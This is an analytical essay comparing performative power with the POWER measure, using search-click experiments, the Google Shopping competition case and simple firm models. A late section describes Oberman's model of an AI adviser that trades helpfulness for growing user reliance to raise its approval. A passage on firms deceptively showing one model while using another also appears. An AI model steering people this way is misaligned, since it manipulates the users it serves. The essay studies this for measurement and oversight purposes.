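Calculating PP exactly would require knowing the effect of every change a firm could make. But PP is the largest of these effects, so the effect of any one available change is a lower bound. Hardt and colleagues use this to get an estimate from a study that wasn't about performative power.

In 2015, Narayanan and Kalyanam studied advertisements shown next to search results, where each advertisement's score determines its slot. They compared advertisements just above and just below the cutoff for the top slot, where differences in clicks should come from the slot itself. The first slot brought 0.0048 more clicks per impression than the second, or about five more for every 1,000 times an advertisement appeared.

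To get a lower bound on PP from this, Hardt and colleagues count each search as a separate "viewer". Their set of changes includes every adjustment to the scores up to the size needed to swap the top two advertisements in every search. Making all the swaps at once is one of these changes, so PP is at least 0.0048.

The average click rate in the second slot was about 0.0233, so the difference is 21% of that rate. Hardt and colleagues conclude that the firm has a substantial ability to shape which advertisements people click on. A 21% difference is large for an advertiser, but the swap changes whether someone clicks on a given advertisement in only about one search in 200. How large the effect looks therefore depends on whose point of view the investigator takes.

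### The Powermeter experiment

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured a search engine's influence experimentally. They had no access to the algorithms of Google Search or Bing, so they wrote a browser extension, Powermeter, that rearranges the results page on the user's computer.

When a participant searched for something, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, chose an arrangement at random and then displayed the result. On Google, it left the page alone or made one of six changes:

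- It swapped the first and second results, the first and third, or the second and third.
- It hid the Shopping box, a panel of product listings, or hid both this box and the advertisements at the top of the page.
- It hid the box and the advertisements and also swapped the first two results.

On Bing, the extension made only the first swap. The arrangement stayed the same if a participant reloaded the page or repeated a search. The extension recorded the position and type of each item participants clicked on, but not their search terms or the websites they visited.

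The experiment had 85 participants and ran from September 2023 to January 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues discarded the data from each participant's first four days, because people might behave differently when they know they are in a study. They also discarded some clicks for technical reasons, which left 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

On an ordinary Google page, the first result received 43% of clicks. After it moved down one place, it received 24%, a loss of 19 percentage points, or 44% of its clicks. The table gives each loss as a proportion of the clicks the result would otherwise have received.

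| Change on Google | Result affected | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Move down one place | First | 44% |
| Move down two places | First | More than 50% |
| Move down one place | Second | 39% |
| *Only searches that normally show a Shopping box:* | | |
| Add the box | First | 23% |
| Add the box and advertisements | First | 44% |
| Add the box and move down one place | First | 53% |
| Add the box and advertisements, and move down one place | First | 66% |

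The extension never added anything to a page. For the last four rows, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared pages that still had the box or advertisements with a baseline of pages where these were hidden.

The large figures at the bottom of the table come from searches with a Shopping box, which made up only 3.2% of the recorded events, or roughly 1,500 clicks. If those clicks were spread evenly over the seven arrangements, each had about 200. The effect appeared even larger on Bing than on Google, but that estimate is based on about 600 searches, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise caution.

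Clicks depended on relevance as well as position. Whichever result came first received the most clicks, but Google's own first choice received more in that place than the second or third result did when the extension put it there. The loss of clicks from moving down one place was also larger for searches with more matching pages. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suspect that the top results for these searches are closer in quality, which would give position more influence over what people click.

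#### Why the result is a lower bound

The first swap shows that Google's performative power over these searches is at least 0.19, if we measure only whether someone clicks on the result that normally comes first. The true value could be higher for several reasons.

Google could make many other changes, and one of them might have a larger effect. For example, moving the first result down two places raises the bound to 0.27. Opposite changes in individual behaviour can also cancel out in an average, as they did when the platform promoted news to some viewers and hid it from others. The experiment compares the average share of clicks under two arrangements, so it would not detect these changes, but PP would include them.

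The bound also depends on which clicks we count. Powermeter recorded only clicks, so when the first result's share fell by 0.19, the shares of the other items on the page rose by 0.19 in total. A distance that added up the sizes of the changes for every item would therefore be at least 0.38.

Even though the estimate is described as a lower bound, chance could have made the measured effect larger than the true effect for these participants, and the effect for other people could be smaller still. The participants may not be typical, because Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited people they could reach personally or by email. But they cite a European Commission finding of similar size, for a shift of two places among users in the United Kingdom.

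#### Interference between users

Performative power concerns a change that reaches the whole population at once, but an experiment changes what only some people see. To estimate performative power from an experiment, we have to assume that people's responses don't depend on what other people see.

This is reasonable for search results over a short period, since people rarely watch each other search. It would be badly wrong for the navigation system. Sending one driver down the country road might save her ten minutes, but sending a thousand would block it, so an experiment on single drivers wouldn't show what happens to travel times when everyone gets the same advice. The definition of PP still covers this case, because it compares the current situation with the one that would follow from the change, but this method of estimating PP fails.

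Powermeter also requires that a person's searches don't affect each other. If a strange ranking made someone lose trust in the first result, their later clicks would change too. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore kept the changes small, and early testers gave no sign of noticing them. An experiment on Bing in the European Commission's investigation of Google had to end after one week because users were sensitive to the worse results.

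Participants couldn't learn to expect a particular arrangement because it varied at random. If Google always put the most useful result second, people might learn to look there, and the effect might shrink. The experiment therefore measures how people respond before they have had a chance to adapt.

### From clicks to a competition case

The experiment followed a real dispute. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its results, often by several places, and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the ruling in 2024.

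A rival service cares about its total number of visitors, not only those who arrive from a search page. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give a hypothetical calculation:

1. Suppose 80% of the visits to a rival's website come through Google.
2. Suppose 70% of those visits happen when the website is one of the top two results.
3. Moving the first result down and adding a box and advertisements cost it 66% of its clicks. Assume that the second result would lose a fifth less, about 53%, and apply this lower figure to both.
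4. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the website's visits.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that, to have much power over a website, a firm therefore needs both a strong effect on its own pages and a large share of the relevant traffic. A search engine that could redirect every click but supplied only 1% of a website's visitors would have little power over that website.

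The 30% comes from the smallest and least certain part of the data. It also includes the effect of advertisements, although the case was about Google's treatment of comparison services. The box and the lower position alone cause a 53% loss, and using that figure instead of 66% would reduce the result to about 24%. That is still a large share of a business's customers, but the calculation illustrates the method and isn't a finding about any actual website. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that how to fit the approach into existing law is still an open question.

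### Time, harm and collective action

Recent surveys place performative power within a much larger literature on performative prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the basic setup in that literature is a special case of a Markov decision process. The firm's actions are the models it could deploy, the transition rule determines what data each model would produce, and the reward depends on the model's loss. This setup assumes that people respond only to the current model, but researchers have since studied versions in which earlier models also affect the response. Creators may need months to change their videos, so an estimate of performative power can depend on how long after a change to the model someone measures it.

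Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, review 84 works on performative prediction and present PP as a related concept. Their medical examples show why a large effect need not be a bad one. A hospital predicts which patients are likely to return soon after discharge so that it can help them avoid returning. Predicting that a patient will die can make the death more likely if doctors respond by withdrawing treatment. The two cases would look the same on a measure of how many outcomes change. Fybish and Susnjak therefore propose assessing the strength of a prediction's influence separately from the severity of its impact. Hardt and colleagues likewise describe PP as a way to flag situations that deserve investigation, and say that it takes further argument to show that power causes harm.

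People can also influence the predictor. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a strategy in which a group of users agree to put a hidden signal, such as an invisible watermark, in their data and pair it with the label they want the predictor to learn. If the group supplies 1% of the training data and the signal occurs in only 0.01% of ordinary data, then in an idealised model the predictor will give the desired label to at least 99% of items that carry the signal. The model assumes that the firm fits its training data perfectly and that the group can change its own labels. If the label decides which items the platform promotes, the group's extra income is at least its success rate times the income that promotion brings. A group can therefore gain more by influencing the platform's predictions when those predictions have a larger effect on what people earn.

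## Whether POWER and a predictor's measured effect can be compared

PP and POWER both describe what someone could do, while an experiment on a predictor measures what one particular change did. A comparison therefore involves three quantities:

- The effect of one deployed change is how far that change moves people on average.
- PP is the largest such effect among all the changes the firm could make.
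- POWER is how well the best available policy would do, on average over the goals in D.

In the earlier example of a video platform with four viewers, promoting news to everyone has an effect of 10 minutes. The platform's PP is 20 minutes, because it could also promote news to two viewers and hide it from the other two. To calculate the platform's POWER, we would also need a collection of goals and the value each goal places on these outcomes.

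The formula for PP can also give the effect of a single change, so the two are easy to confuse. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest using it either to ask whether a platform could cause some change or to quantify something the platform has already done. For a single past change, the set of available changes has only one member, so the formula returns the effect of that change.

Fybish and Susnjak define a related term, "performativity strength", as the extent to which deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it is later trained or evaluated on. This measure also describes one deployed model, and it doesn't count changes in individuals that cancel out. Promoting news to two viewers and hiding it from the others changes every viewer's viewing time by 20 minutes but leaves the distribution unchanged, so the strength is zero.

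| | Effect of one change | PP | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has it | A change made to a given population | A firm with given users and available changes | A state of an environment |
| Baseline | What people would do without the change | What people do now | None |
| Unit | Distance, such as minutes or clicks | Distance, such as minutes or clicks | Reward per step |
| Time horizon | However long the measurement lasts | One choice and the response to it | The whole future, discounted by γ |
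| Role of goals | None | None, except through the choice of distance | An average over D |
| How we can know it | By experiment, or from a natural experiment | An experiment gives a lower bound | By calculation from a full model |

Because their baselines differ, a firm that can't change anything has a PP of 0, but an agent that can't change anything has a POWER of 1/2 when rewards are independent and uniform. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman 2026) studies an AI system that can act only by advising a person. It requires a measure of the system's power to reflect "steering, not luck" and to be zero if the system's messages have no effect. PP meets both requirements, but POWER meets them only if we subtract what the agent would get by leaving things as they are.

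### A new owner would inherit PP

Like POWER, PP is largely a property of a position. Suppose a new owner buys the video platform and keeps its users, software and staff. The old owner wanted people to watch more videos, and the new one wants to influence an election. The new owner can make the same changes as the old one, and viewers respond to them in the same way, so PP is the same as before the sale.

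Facts about the owner can still affect PP. For example, if viewers distrust the new owner and stop following recommendations, PP falls. Similarly, an agent's POWER depends on how other agents behave.

The owner's skill affects PP if the investigator counts only changes that the firm's engineers know how to make. PP then resembles suboptimal POWER. If the investigator counts every predictor that the firm's computers could run, hiring better engineers doesn't increase PP, just as having a map doesn't increase a walker's POWER.

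The owner's aims can affect PP if the investigator excludes changes that lose money, as Hardt and colleagues do in their model of two competing firms. An owner who would accept losses to win an election has more changes available than one who wouldn't, so their PP may be higher.

The changes available to a firm also include what it tells people. In *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026) note that people respond to the model they believe a firm is using, which may differ from the one it uses to make decisions. In one example, an airline uses one pricing model to attract customers on comparison sites and another to set the final price on its own site. If an investigator considered only changes to the final price, and customers never anticipated them, the airline would seem to have no power over who visits its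 site. But it could still attract visitors by changing the prices it advertises on comparison sites.

### Two firms in one model

We can calculate both measures in a simple model that comes from neither literature. A firm makes one change to its predictor or leaves it as it is, and the outcome then lasts forever. The data are the hours per day that each viewer spends on each type of video, and the distance is the total change in those hours.

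Firm A's only alternative to the status quo adds an hour of news to every viewer's day. Firm B has ten alternatives, each adding six minutes of a different type of video.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to the status quo | 1 | 10 |
| Distance of each from the status quo | 1 | 0.1 |
| PP | 1 | 0.1 |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 2/3 | 11/12 |

Both firms can reach every outcome in one step and stay there, so their POWER equals the upper bound that Turner and colleagues prove, which is the expected value of the highest reward. Including the status quo, firm A chooses between two outcomes and firm B among 11, so firm A's POWER is 2/3 and firm B's is 11/12 at every γ.

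Firm A has ten times the PP of firm B but less POWER. PP doesn't depend on the number of alternatives, so firm B's PP would still be 0.1 if the firm could promote any of a thousand types of video. Firm B's POWER would still be 11/12 if each of its changes added one second of viewing instead of six minutes, because POWER with independent rewards doesn't depend on how far apart the outcomes are.

### Best-case gain and average gain

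Both measures can be written in terms of how much a firm could gain by leaving the status quo, so they are more closely related than this example suggests.

Let d(f) be the average distance by which change f moves people, so that PP is the largest value of d(f). A goal gives a value v(f) to the outcome of each change and a value v(0) to the status quo. Consider only goals for which the values of any two outcomes differ by at most one unit per unit of average distance between them. Then:

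1. The outcome of f is at distance d(f) from the status quo, so the gain v(f) − v(0) is at most d(f).
2. No change has a d(f) greater than PP, so no change can gain more than PP.
3. One possible goal is to be as far from the status quo as possible, with v(f) = d(f) and v(0) = 0. It meets the condition, because the distances of two outcomes from the status quo can't differ by more than the distance between the outcomes. Its best available gain is exactly PP.

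PP is therefore the largest gain over the status quo that any goal of this kind allows. (If no single change attains the supremum in the definition of PP, the gains can still come as close to it as we like.)

Hardt and colleagues prove a similar result for competing firms. If no firm can do better by changing only its own model, each firm's loss is within L × PP of the lowest possible loss on the data as they stand, where L is how sharply the loss responds to the data. The derivation above has no factor of 4, unlike their bound for a single firm, because it compares only one outcome with the status quo.

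A measure like POWER takes the best gain for each goal and then averages over goals. In the two-firm model, this average gain is POWER minus the average reward of the status quo. It is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 for firm A and 11/12 − 1/2 = 5/12 for firm B. An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it. So if D contains only goals that meet the condition,

POWER ≤ average reward of the status quo + PP.

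Firm B's average gain of 5/12 is greater than its PP of 0.1, so some of the goals in that average must break the condition. Under independent uniform rewards, a goal can assign almost 0 to the status quo and almost 1 to an outcome only 0.1 away, so its value changes by nearly ten units per unit of distance. No goal breaks the condition for firm A, because its two outcomes are one unit apart and their rewards differ by at most 1.

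Now suppose that each alternative differs in value from the status quo by a random amount, uniform between −d and +d, where d is its distance from the status quo. Firm A's alternative is better than the status quo half the time, and then by 0.5 on average, so Firm A's average gain is 0.25. Firm B chooses the best of ten alternatives and the status quo, and its average gain is about 0.082.

| Goals | Best case, A | Best case, B | Average, A | Average, B |
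|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform rewards | 1 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.417 |
| Values limited by distance | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.082 |

Firm A leads in both columns of the bottom row, so averaging instead of taking the best case doesn't reverse the ranking on its own. The ranking reverses because independent rewards ignore distance. Under independent rewards, firm A loses its advantage even in the best case, and firm B has the higher average because it has more alternatives.

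With values limited by distance, firm B's average gain can't exceed its PP of 0.1, so firm B could never overtake firm A in this example by adding more changes of the same size. But a higher PP doesn't always mean a higher average gain. If only 5% of goals benefited from an extra hour of news, firm A's average gain could be at most 0.05, less than firm B's 0.082.

#### When the rankings must agree

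Oberman explains that POWER, empowerment and the largest possible displacement from a default each reduce the same set of reachable futures to a single number. If one agent can bring about every future that another can, it scores at least as high on all three measures. The measures can rank two agents in opposite orders only if each agent can bring about some future that the other can't.

Firms A and B are such a pair. A firm C that started from the same status quo and could make any of their changes would have a PP of 1 and a POWER of 12/13, so it would score at least as high as either of them on both measures. Its PP would only equal firm A's, though, because the ten smaller changes don't increase the largest change it can make. Tarsney defines a more demanding kind of inclusion that guarantees the agent with more power a strictly higher expected utility.

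### Goals about totals and goals about predictions

PP measures changes in individuals, but many firms care only about totals. An advertiser, for example, may value a minute of viewing equally whoever watches. The best-case gain for such a firm depends on how far the distribution of data can move. The Wasserstein distance measures this as the smallest average distance that people's data would have to move to turn one distribution into another. Hardt and colleagues prove that the current distribution moves by at most PP, since matching each person's data before the change with their own data after it is always one way to turn the old distribution into the new one.

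In the example with four viewers, only promoting news to everyone moves the distribution, by 10 minutes. A platform that treats all viewers' minutes alike can therefore gain at most 10, although its PP is 20. The full 20 matters only for goals that distinguish between individuals. For example, an owner who wanted to influence an election might care a lot about the first two viewers if they lived in a marginal constituency.

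Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, a standard theorem, makes the first limit exact. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the maximum difference between them in the average value of any function of a person's data that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. PP is the corresponding maximum for goals that may also depend on who each person is and where they started.

The bound doesn't apply directly to goals that depend on anything besides people's data. A bank's prediction error, for example, depends on what applicants do and the model it uses to predict them. Even a bank with no performative power can reduce its error by learning a better model.

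An example adapted from Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Suppose that applicants fall into two groups. If the bank publishes a predicted repayment rate of 50% for everyone, 70% of one group and 30% of the other repay their loans. If the bank instead raises its prediction for the first group and lowers it for the second by the same amount, each group's repayment rate moves in the same direction as its prediction, by a fifth as much.

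- If the bank has to use the model it publishes, the best it can do is to predict about 83% and 17%. About 77% and 23% then repay, and the average squared error is 0.183.
- If it can use a different model in secret, it can publish 100% and 0%. Then 80% and 20% repay, and it can predict exactly these rates. The error falls to 0.16.

The bank can publish the same predictions in both cases, so its PP over applicants is the same. But the bank achieves its goal better when it can mislead applicants. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove more generally that a firm can reduce its error by showing one model and using another. The ability to deceive people can therefore increase a firm's POWER for some goals without increasing its PP.

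### Effects that build up

The derivation assumed that a firm makes one choice and its effect then lasts forever. A real platform can change its predictor again, and small effects can add up. PP covers only one choice, whereas POWER accounts for everything the firm could do later.

Suppose an app can each day persuade 5% of the people who still have a habit to give it up, and nobody starts again. If giving up the habit counts as a distance of 1, the app's PP on the first day is 0.05. If the app keeps persuading people at this rate and γ is 0.9, its users spend about 31% of their discounted time without the habit. For an owner who wants people to give it up, the long-run gain is about six times the first day's PP.

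Oberman gives a general limit on how much a system can change the total discounted reward. If the system can shift the probabilities of what happens next by at most κ at every step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total can change by at most κ/(1 − γ)². With κ at 0.05 and γ at 0.9, the limit is 5, half of the maximum possible total of 10. The habit example reaches 31%, so a small effect at each step can produce much of the change the limit allows.

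A system may also be able to increase its own influence. In Oberman's model, a person follows an AI system's advice some fraction of the time, called their reliance, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The system earns approval, which rises with reliance. It can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that makes the person rely on it more.

In Oberman's worked example, each message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 units and closes 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance. Each unit of reliance adds one unit of approval per round. Suppose reliance starts at zero and doesn't fade.

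- If γ is below about 0.909, the system does best by always giving the most helpful answer, and reliance stays at zero.
- If γ is 0.95, it does best by building reliance for 64 rounds. The person then follows its advice about 47% of the time.
- If γ is 0.95 but the system's influence returns to zero after every session, it never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds. In sessions of 16 rounds, it does.

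The system's measured influence on the first day would be zero, because the person didn't yet follow any advice. A POWER calculation for the same day would include the influence the system could gain later. A limit on the first day's influence can't rule out a large loss later unless the limit accounts for how long the relationship will last.

These results come from a deliberately simple model, whose equation for reliance Oberman calls a caricature, so they can't be used to estimate how quickly people come to rely on real systems. But they show that the one-choice comparison can fail even when the measurement on the first day is perfect.

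We could repair the comparison by considering whole sequences of predictors instead of single changes, and everything people do in the discounted future instead of present data. The same derivation would then give a long-run PP. Oberman defines something close to this for one person, as the largest difference an adviser could make to the states the person visits and the actions they take, with each visit discounted as in F(s). This version doesn't measure how far apart two different outcomes are, so it would give firms A and B the same score, since each can leave the status quo completely.

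### Gains for the firm and losses for users

We might also learn something about people's POWER from a predictor's effect on them. Suppose a person in Oberman's model would earn 1 per round alone and has a reliance of 0.3. An adviser could direct them to something worthless 30% of the time, so they can guarantee themselves only 0.7 per round. Oberman measures human power by calculating this guaranteed amount for each goal a person might have.

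Oberman proves that if advice can recommend anything the person could have done anyway, relying on it more never raises the success they can guarantee, whatever their goal. Greater reliance also increases the adviser's possible influence, so the largest effect a system could have is directly linked to the power of the person it affects.

The adviser's actual effect may be very different. If it always recommends what the person would have chosen, it changes nothing, and the person still earns 1 per round. A large actual effect can also be good for people. For example, a navigation service that sends drivers along a faster road changes their behaviour and helps them reach their destinations. Oberman's accounting subtracts such help from the loss, but PP measures only how much people's behaviour has changed.

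The proof also assumes that people who don't follow advice ignore it completely. A driver who sees an unusual recommendation, guesses there is traffic ahead and takes a third route doesn't fit the model. Such a driver can guarantee at least as much as one who ignores the advice, and Oberman leaves open whether the guarantee still falls steadily as reliance rises.

### Influence without a goal

The derivation of PP as a gain for some goal doesn't assume that the predictor or the firm has that goal. A traffic forecast, for example, can fill a road with cars without having any goal of doing so. The derivation shows what someone who had the goal could gain from the firm's position. The goal that attains PP is to move people as far as possible from their current behaviour in any direction, which few firms would want to do.

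POWER is hypothetical in the same way, since it averages over goals the agent may not have. The measures differ in who could act. A deployed predictor usually makes no choices of its own. It produces scores, and the firm or its training process determines which predictor comes next, so PP describes the options open to the firm. In the search experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, clicks changed even though neither Google nor its ranking algorithm had chosen the new arrangements.

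If a system could choose its own updates, we could describe its position with either PP or POWER. Even then, a large effect on people wouldn't show that the system had caused it in order to achieve something.

### What D and the distance leave to the investigator

Oberman rejects measures that need a distribution over reward functions, on the grounds that the person in the model has one set of goals. PP needs a distance instead of a distribution, and in the derivation that distance determines which goals count and how much each can gain. If the investigator decided that a minute of firm B's videos mattered 20 times as much as a minute of news, firm B's PP would be 2 and firm A's would still be 1.

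POWER depends on D and, as in the example of the room with the lamp, on how finely the model divides up the outcomes. Suppose firm A could also choose which of 20 nearly identical news programmes to promote. If the model treated these as separate outcomes with independent rewards, firm A's POWER would rise from 2/3 to 21/22, above firm B's 11/12, but firm A's PP would remain 1. Heitzig and Potham avoid treating single states as goals partly because the resulting set of goals would cause problems when someone refines the model.

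Goals that respect distance largely solve this problem, because they give almost the same value to programmes that are almost the same. Being able to choose between two such programmes then adds little to the average gain. The distance used for PP could therefore improve a measure like POWER. But someone would still have to justify that distance, and it could give too little weight to small changes that matter a great deal, such as a few minutes of emergency warnings.

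The choice of population can also reverse the ranking of two firms by PP. Suppose ten million people use firm B's platform, and 100,000 of them also use firm A's. Measured over each firm's own users, PP is 1 for firm A and 0.1 for firm B. If nobody else responds to firm A's changes, its PP over all ten million is 0.01, below firm B's 0.1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the general rule that PP over a population is at least the PP over part of it multiplied by that part's share of the whole.

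### Data for a fair comparison

To compare two real firms on both measures, an investigator would need the following:

- A common population, and a list of the changes each firm could make to its predictors and to what it tells people about them.
- The full effect of every change on all the behaviour that matters. The size of the largest effect is enough for PP, but the average gain also depends on its direction and on what the other changes would do.
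- Evidence of how long the effects last, whether the firm can reverse them, and whether one change makes people more or less responsive to the next.
- A distance, a discount rate, and a collection of goals with weights.

The distribution over goals needs an interpretation as well as weights. Thorstad describes it as an agent's own uncertainty about its rewards. A regulator might instead use it to represent the different aims that a firm's present or future owners could have. The two interpretations could lead to very different weights, even for the same platform and users.

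Experiments can provide only some of this. In the Powermeter experiment, the first search result's share of clicks fell by 0.19 when it moved down one place, which gives a lower bound on Google's PP.

The same figure gives a lower bound on the average gain once we choose some goals. Suppose each goal assigns a fixed value to the first result's share of clicks, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 per unit of share. For the half of the goals that assign a negative value, moving the result down yields an average gain of 0.095. The average gain across all the goals is therefore at least 0.0475. Google's other options could raise this average but not lower it. However, 0.0475 is a lower bound on POWER above the status quo only if the effect also lasts, which a short experiment with changing arrangements can't show.

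If D contains only goals unrelated to clicks, the same measurement gives a lower bound of zero, which implies nothing about POWER. We also can't infer that Google has more POWER than a firm with a measured effect of 0.05, because the other firm might have many more distinct outcomes available, as firm B does, or be able to build up its influence over time.
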